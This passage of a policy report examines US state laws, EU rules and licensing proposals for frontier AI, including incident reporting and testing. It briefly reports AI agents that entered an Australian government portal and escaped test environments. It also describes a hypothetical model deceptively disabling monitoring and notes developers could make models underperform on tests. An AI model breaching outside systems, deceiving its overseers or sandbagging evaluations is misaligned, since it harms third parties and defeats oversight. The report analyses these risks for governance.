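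According to Nolan, a developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, rather than a single agency. They hold the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of access, and reportedly limit its use even by the developer's employees. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government may classify the benchmarks that the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models qualify.

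This removes one weakness of the earlier pledges, because someone other than the developer or its paid auditor examines the model. The limit on employees also applies to internal use, which many proposals ignore. But a developer can decline to take part, and it has most reason to decline when it expects a bad result. Nolan also describes no requirement that a developer change or delay a model after a poor review.

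People with quite different aims have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in the open.

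Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. If customers came to expect a review, developers would find it hard to refuse one, and Thierer's description would be more accurate than it is now. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

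### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. The company removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals.

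Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company alone to bind itself while competitors kept going. Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that without fixed thresholds for action, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people became alarmed.

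A promise to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and that reason is strongest when rivals are close behind. The revised policy therefore no longer requires a pause in the situation where the old one would have made a difference. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition was no surprise. Still, its critics have not shown that a pause by one company would have slowed the others. Only a rule that also bound its rivals would have removed Anthropic's stated reason for the change, and no company can make such a rule by itself. Anthropic had signed a similar promise in Seoul, and nobody could enforce either promise.

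### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Every member of its main trade association had to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and chemical process safety. In the early years companies reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

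King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from a programme's reputation without paying for the improvements.

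*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) also found that the programme increased pollution, with members' plants emitting about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of other companies. Yet a companion study by the same economists, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that the programme made accidents much less likely. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers may likewise work better against the theft of model weights, which would badly hurt the developer, than against a biological attack, whose victims would mostly be other people.

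American nuclear operators went much further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every operator joined. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant would threaten them all. INPO sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other operators, to examine and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives see one another's when they meet. A bad grade can also raise a plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer.

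INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, severely criticising its managers, and the company's top executives soon left.

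Safety improved in the years after INPO's founding. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO, because the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot make the comparison between members and non-members that King and Lenox made for chemicals.

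Peer pressure could have some force among frontier developers, since they are few, as nuclear operators were, and their chief executives know one another's companies well. A catastrophe at one developer might also lead to harsh laws for all of them. But the utilities that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) were mostly local monopolies and lost no customers by helping one another. Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investors, and an inspector would need to see some of the information they hide from rivals. Nuclear utilities also pay their mutual insurer more if they get a bad safety grade, and frontier developers have no such insurer. INPO's inspectors could draw on years of experience with working reactors, while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities.

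The signatories of the 2026 accord could copy part of the design of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by agreeing on one set of standards, having a common inspector grade them against it, and sharing the grades with one another's boards. But they could not create a regulator with the power to shut them down, and managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored INPO until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down.

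## Requiring safety plans and incident reports

A developer that adopts a safety framework voluntarily can usually ignore or rewrite it without breaking any law. But since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety practices, and the state can fine them for not following what they published. The developers still choose those practices themselves.

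This design is known as "trust but verify". In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits, a "kill switch" and clearer legal liability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, which adopted "trust but verify" as its guiding principle. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then expanded his later bill, SB 53, to follow the report's approach, as announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

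Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 assessment. Legislators may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce the evidence they lack. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

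The law does more to build trust than to enable verification. It gives officials no new power to test a model or inspect a developer's offices, and it requires no outside audit. Officials must rely largely on what developers send them, what employees report, and what is discovered after something goes wrong.

### What California requires

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer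 or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework on these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The law does not set the thresholds itself, so the developer in the earlier example could still choose a definition of "serious help" that its new model does not meet.

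The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did, as long as it publicly explained why. But breaking the promise before changing the framework violates the law.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made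 them reasonably and in good faith.

Companies never release some models, and use others for important internal work before releasing them. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", a narrow category of events, to the Office. A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the Office only has to review developers' reports.

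The last set of duties protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation probably played a part in a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

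SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The gap is smaller than that title suggests because, as METR points out, general Californian law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of SB 53 or another statute. An engineer outside the safety team has the least protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. There could be many such dangers, since SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards.

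### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. The act also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contact people, renew it every two years, and help pay for the state office that administers the law. The developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without this statement, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), RAISE omits some of California's provisions, including its whistleblower protections.

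Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although METR notes that the duty to keep a framework begins a year later, along with a new duty to hire an independent auditor. Incident reports must go to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement.

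Its whistleblower rules go further than California's. METR notes that one provision protects employees who disclose a violation in good faith but doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may cover employees who go to the press. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would also require developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make companies easier to compare.

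### Which events count, and when the clock starts

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
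- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All of these except the last require actual harm, and the last does not cover deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable in any of the three states, even though the thieves could use the model later.

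The EU's code of practice, which shows developers how to comply with the AI Act, covers more kinds of harm and sets reporting deadlines based on severity. METR lists a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, as a reportable incident in itself.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
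| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
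| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. After the first report, the EU's AI Office also expects the developer to send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports have to analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events and any corrective measures, none of which California requires.

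Small differences in wording could change when the reporting deadline starts. Suppose engineers see on a Monday that a model has disabled part of the company's monitoring. They establish by Wednesday that it did so deceptively, and the company's lawyers decide two weeks later that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours would probably run from Wednesday, when the company had the facts. In California, the developer could argue that it did not "discover" a critical safety incident until the lawyers had decided. New York's law lists both starting points, joined by "or", and does not say that the earlier one applies, although a 72-hour limit would mean little otherwise.

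The reporting deadline doesn't run from the incident itself, so a developer with poor monitoring may have months before any deadline applies. A developer's framework must say how it identifies incidents, but poor monitoring would break the law only if the framework had promised better.

### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. This became known as the Medicare incident, after the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after the company found out.

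SB 53 was in force throughout. The agent did not steal a model's weights, and there is no sign that anyone died or was injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident. The case is also a poor fit for a third kind, harm from a catastrophic risk. The agent's conduct may well have amounted to an unsupervised cyberattack, which the definition lists, but access to some files falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A lawyer could argue that any harm counts once a model behaves in one of the listed ways, but that reading would make the thresholds almost pointless.

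The remaining ground for a report is deception, but breaking into someone else's portal does not by itself deceive the developer. If the agent hid what it was doing from OpenAI's monitoring, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. Otherwise, SB 53 probably required no report.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. They use the same definition, so they would have led to the same answer, though the deadline would have been shorter if the incident had qualified.

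The EU code is the most likely to have required a report. OpenAI has signed it. Unauthorised access to a government's files could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, or as serious harm to fundamental rights if the files contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI could dispute whether the breach was serious, or whether the code covers an incident in Australia. If the agent was running on a model that had not yet reached the market, OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act did not apply.

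| Regime | Would it have required a report? | Latest date for a report, if so |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York and Illinois, had their laws been in force | Probably not, for the same reason | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August to 5 September |

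Each range runs from the deadline if OpenAI learned of the incident on 1 August to the deadline if it learned on 31 August. A report on 10 September would have missed the New York, Illinois and five-day EU deadlines in every case. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

Even a report filed on time might not have helped Australia, which is now planning its own law. Under the state laws, developers send ordinary incident reports to state agencies, which may pass them to other authorities, but developers don't have to tell the organisation whose system a model entered. Requiring them to notify the victim would have been more useful here than a shorter deadline.

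In August, OpenAI proposed changing SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If the Australian agent was in training or evaluation, such monitoring might have shortened the delay between June and August. The incident would still not have been reportable unless legislators also changed the definition.

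In an order of 18 September, Newsom addressed the definition by asking state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hackings like those OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer. He also asked how to require independent verification of safety frameworks, which would provide some of the checking that SB 53 lacks.

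### The first year in California

Much of what SB 53 has produced is confidential. The main exception is safety frameworks, which large developers must publish on their websites. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks before the law took effect, so a count at the end of 2026 would not show how many exist because of the law. SB 53 creates no register of the developers it covers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a covered developer has failed to publish a framework.

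California has published no figures on the incident reports it has received, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's list of official reports. It will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. If it shows very few incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether developers had few, failed to notice them, or correctly decided that the law didn't cover them. The Attorney General must begin publishing similar information about whistleblowers' reports on the same date, but the law requires no public summary of the risk assessments for internal use.

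There is no official count of alleged breaches either. In one public dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 made the question of whether a company kept its word a legal one as well, but the answer still depends on a framework that the company wrote and can change.

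Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and think others should follow. They note that models have since been documented exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into external databases, risks that were hypothetical when the law passed. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The Medicare incident supports their concern about missing information, since the law probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

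### Vague frameworks and redactions

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the law "falls far short" of protecting the public.

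The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a persuasive argument against fixing particular tests in a statute, but holding companies to their own words also gives them a reason to write vaguely. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for 20 named dangers. New York's requirement that frameworks be detailed should help, provided officials are willing to reject those that aren't.

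Developers can also remove passages from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that companies often redact the safety plans they publish. Some redactions are justified, since a full account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. Under SB 53, the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to show officials the original.

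The EU code handles this better in one respect. Developers that sign it send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may see less than in California, but developers have less reason to withhold trade secrets from officials bound to confidentiality than from competitors. California could require both public summaries and full confidential copies.

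### Whether officials can use what they receive

A full copy is only useful to someone who can understand it. California's Office of Emergency Services also has to plan for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and it may not be able to judge from a developer's "short and plain statement" whether a model's deception was a warning sign. Singer and colleagues list decisions California still has to make, including how to sort incident information. The state has begun to hire for this work, and one of their co-authors now works at the Office. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that competition for such people is strong. New York can charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the office's budget depends less on the state's other priorities.

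Widening the definition of an incident could also send too many reports to officials with few technical staff. Frontier developers run enormous numbers of tests, and a rule that covered every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction might make the important cases hard to find. That is a reason to widen the definition carefully, but the present law is so narrow that it probably did not cover the Medicare incident. A wider rule could require quick reports when a model gets into an outside system and periodic summaries of lesser events. All three state laws also let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty through equivalent federal rules if officials designate them, which would reduce duplication.

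### Learning from near misses

A company may also hesitate to report an incident because the report could be used against it. If a model escaped because the developer had skipped a safeguard in its framework, the report would help prove a violation. American companies cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although individual employees can. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not stop the Attorney General from relying on them. The law punishes large developers for failing to report, but this deters them little when nobody else knows about the incident.

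Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

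The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and circulate warnings about hazards. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. Separate rules require airlines to report accidents.

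*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. A system modelled on NASA's would go further by giving developers' staff a reason to report. An engineer could describe how an agent got past a control, even if no one was harmed, and a body separate from the Attorney General could warn other developers about the weakness. Such warnings might be useful to more than one company, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had models break out of test environments in 2026.

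Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A competitor might recognise a company from a description of its testing system. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report it. The protection would have to exclude deliberate violations and incidents that the law already requires developers to report, or a company could use a near-miss report to escape a penalty. When an agent reaches a government's files, as in the Medicare incident, a compulsory report and a prompt warning to the victim would be more appropriate.

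## Requiring a licence before training or release

A licensing law forbids training or release until the developer has convinced an authority to allow it, whereas a reporting law lets a developer release a model even after truthfully disclosing a danger. No American law requires frontier developers to obtain such a licence, and neither does the EU AI Act, although the European Commission can restrict a model already on the market. China comes closest, because many providers there must pass an official review before they offer a generative AI service to the public.

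### Four kinds of permission

The word "licence" covers arrangements that require very different things of officials. Under registration, which requires the least, a developer files basic facts about itself and its models, and the authority checks only that the filing is complete. New York's disclosure statement for large developers is an example. Even this modest duty needs to be enforced. In a sample of American clinical trials, almost 55 per cent broke the federal rules on reporting to a public database. Sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials were reluctant to impose them.

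A company licence works like a banking licence. The authority judges whether the company is fit to build or sell frontier models, and its decision applies to every model the company makes. An authority can also license training runs or finished models individually. The table shows what each arrangement typically involves.

| Arrangement | What the developer submits | What the authority decides | Renewal and withdrawal |
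|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Its identity, its models' size and training, known risks | Whether the filing is complete | The developer updates the filing; the authority can penalise false or missing entries |
| Company licence | Evidence of its risk management, security, testing and incident reporting | Whether the company is fit to build or sell frontier models | The authority reviews the company periodically; revocation stops all the licensed work |
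| Permission for a training run | The design, planned compute, predicted abilities, safeguards and data-centre security | Whether this run can go ahead safely | Permission covers one run; the authority can pause it |
| Approval of a finished model | Test results and a plan for monitoring the model in use | Whether the evidence meets the requirements for the intended use | Major changes need new approval; the authority can order a recall |

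*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design for licensing individual models, based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. Under this design, any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would need approval from a federal agency before training and again before release.

The developer must predict in its first application how well the model will perform at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Officials then compare the predictions with the results. They can halt the run if the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and the developer expects it to improve much further. The developer therefore risks a pause if it underestimates the model, and has to pay for unnecessary safeguards if it overestimates it.

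While the model trains, officials write a list of requirements for its release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The requirements depend on the model and its intended use, so a system for a company's own staff would face different ones from a public chatbot. Similarly, the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules for airliners. If the results show that the model meets the requirements, the agency issues a certificate that specifies how the developer may release it and what the developer must monitor afterwards.

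### The case for deciding in advance

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that fines and public reprimands penalise a developer only after it has broken the rules. That is too late if the developer has released a model and nobody can undo the release. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

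Anderljung and colleagues would consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. A licence for release alone would not cover a model before its release, when thieves can steal it and staff may already be using it. Nor would it cover a model that a company never releases but uses to create other products. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so during safety testing, which a release licence would not cover either.

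Approval also gives companies a reason to produce good evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that a drug company has a strong motive to comply because it cannot sell the drug otherwise, whereas rich technology companies can budget for fines each year.

Anderljung and colleagues supported licensing only if there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing could overburden developers of 2023's models. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a start-up.

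### Licensing bills in Congress

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he supported licensing. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses. Applicants would have needed programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting, and the body could have audited the applicants. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to license dominant technology platforms, including large providers of generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

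The closest successor in the present Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and deploying a model without doing so would cost at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not require models to pass the tests. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences. The bill will lapse too unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027. None of the principles that the FRONTIER Act shares with the White House accord amounts to a licence.

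### What would officials test?

A crash test can imitate common kinds of road accident, but a frontier model is harder to test because it has no single use and its developer may not foresee most of the ways people will use it. A licensing law must also define which updates need new approval. If it includes too many, developers will have to delay fixes as well as new features.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if officials simply copied it from medicine. It is hard to say where the product begins and ends, many companies influence how a model is used, and experts are deeply uncertain about the possible harms. They do not rule approval out, but they expect it to depend on better tests and on lessons from other kinds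 of regulation.

*Certified Safe* concedes much of this. The agency's requirements would have to cover every serious danger, and each requirement would need a test that rarely fails a compliant model or passes a non-compliant one. Many dangers have no such test, so the proposal lists better evaluations among its most urgent recommendations.

### How test errors add up

Even a fairly accurate test can stop more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A test that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones would stop 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones.

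Dangerous models stopped: 20 × 0.90 = 18

Safe models held up: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Share of stopped models that are dangerous: 18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27 per cent

Two dangerous models pass, and nearly three quarters of the models that fail are safe. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

Officials can move these errors around by changing the score at which a model fails. The figures below are illustrative.

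| Test | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held up | Share of stopped models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Strict | 95% | 15% | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Moving from the lenient test to the original one stops four more dangerous models and holds up 39 more safe ones, or about ten safe models for each dangerous one. Moving from the original test to the strict one stops one more dangerous model and holds up another 98 safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 98 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, which may well be true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic but probably isn't true of one that sometimes writes insecure code.

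A second, more thorough test can clear many of the false alarms. Suppose evaluators re-examine only the 67 models that failed the first test, and they catch 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. About 17 dangerous models and 5 safe ones remain blocked, so 77 per cent of the blocked models are dangerous. However, three dangerous models get through instead of two.

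Repeated applications raise the chance that a dangerous model gets a licence. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, and each result is independent, it has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.9^3). The authority would therefore need to ask what the developer had changed since the last failure.

Nobody knows these percentages for frontier models. Officials have few models above 10^26 FLOP to study, and almost no confirmed cases of catastrophically dangerous models to check a test against. A developer could also alter a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities.

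### Experience with drugs and aircraft

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, later refused to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States. After the drug caused birth defects, mostly abroad, a 1962 law extended the review period to 180 days and required proof that drugs work.

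A drug company needs the FDA's permission at several points. After laboratory studies, it applies to begin trials on people, which usually have three phases. If the trials go well, it submits all the results, and a team of experts takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. This resembles requiring permission for a training run and then approval of the finished model, but a drug is much easier to define than an AI model. An approved tablet has the same chemistry a year later, and a trial can measure its effects on thousands of patients.

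The FDA also has experience with narrower kinds of AI. By August 2024 it had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun to let manufacturers seek approval in advance for specified updates. A similar arrangement could let frontier developers make routine repairs without applying again, but it would work less well for updates that add abilities nobody predicted.

Delay can be a serious drawback of licensing. Between 1986 and 1992, the FDA's median drug review took 2.8 years. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Even a ten-month review would be long for frontier AI developers, which now release new versions every few months. *Certified Safe* tries to shorten the wait by having officials and developers plan the tests during training. But Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that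 setting up the agency, its criteria and its standards would take months, if not years.

Even an experienced agency does not always understand what it approves. The FAA left much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and its officials did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would start with far less experience and would have to compete with developers for staff. If it relied on developers' employees to judge the evidence, licensing would give the public little independent protection.

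### Competition and the courts

Stanford HAI also fears that licensing would burden less wealthy developers, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market in a few rich companies. A high compute threshold would reduce the burden on less wealthy developers, because a company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 FLOP can probably afford to apply for a licence. This protection will weaken as compute gets cheaper and smaller firms cross the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, which would help with the cost of applying but would not shorten the wait for a licence.

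Developers denied a licence could also sue. In 1999, a US federal appeals panel held in a suit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that licensing the export of encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case but never issued a final decision. It is unsettled whether publishing model weights counts as speech, so a licence requirement that covered open-weight models would face more legal risk than one that did not. A statute that defined the danger precisely and gave applicants a quick appeal would be easier to defend than one that told officials to approve only "safe" models.

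A paper from the Hoover Institution objects more broadly that dozens of countries pursue frontier AI, researchers publish their knowledge, and no single jurisdiction can limit what capabilities exist. A national licence would indeed be limited, because it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing dangerous weights. It could still be useful, since most of the leading developers are American and a US regulator could stop them from training or releasing a dangerous model.

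### Provisional and staged approval

An authority could approve a model's release in stages, first to the developer's own staff, then to a few thousand outside users, and finally to the public, with monitoring at each stage. Problems that the tests missed might then appear while the developer could still switch the model off. A provisional licence could also expire after six months unless the developer showed that its safeguards had worked in use.

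The FDA has had a similar scheme since 1992. Under accelerated approval, it can approve a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, provided the company completes further trials afterwards. Some companies have taken years to finish those trials, so an AI authority would do better to let approval lapse automatically than to rely on officials to withdraw it from a popular product.

None of this works for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them once they are published. An authority would therefore have to demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before a limited release that the developer controls.

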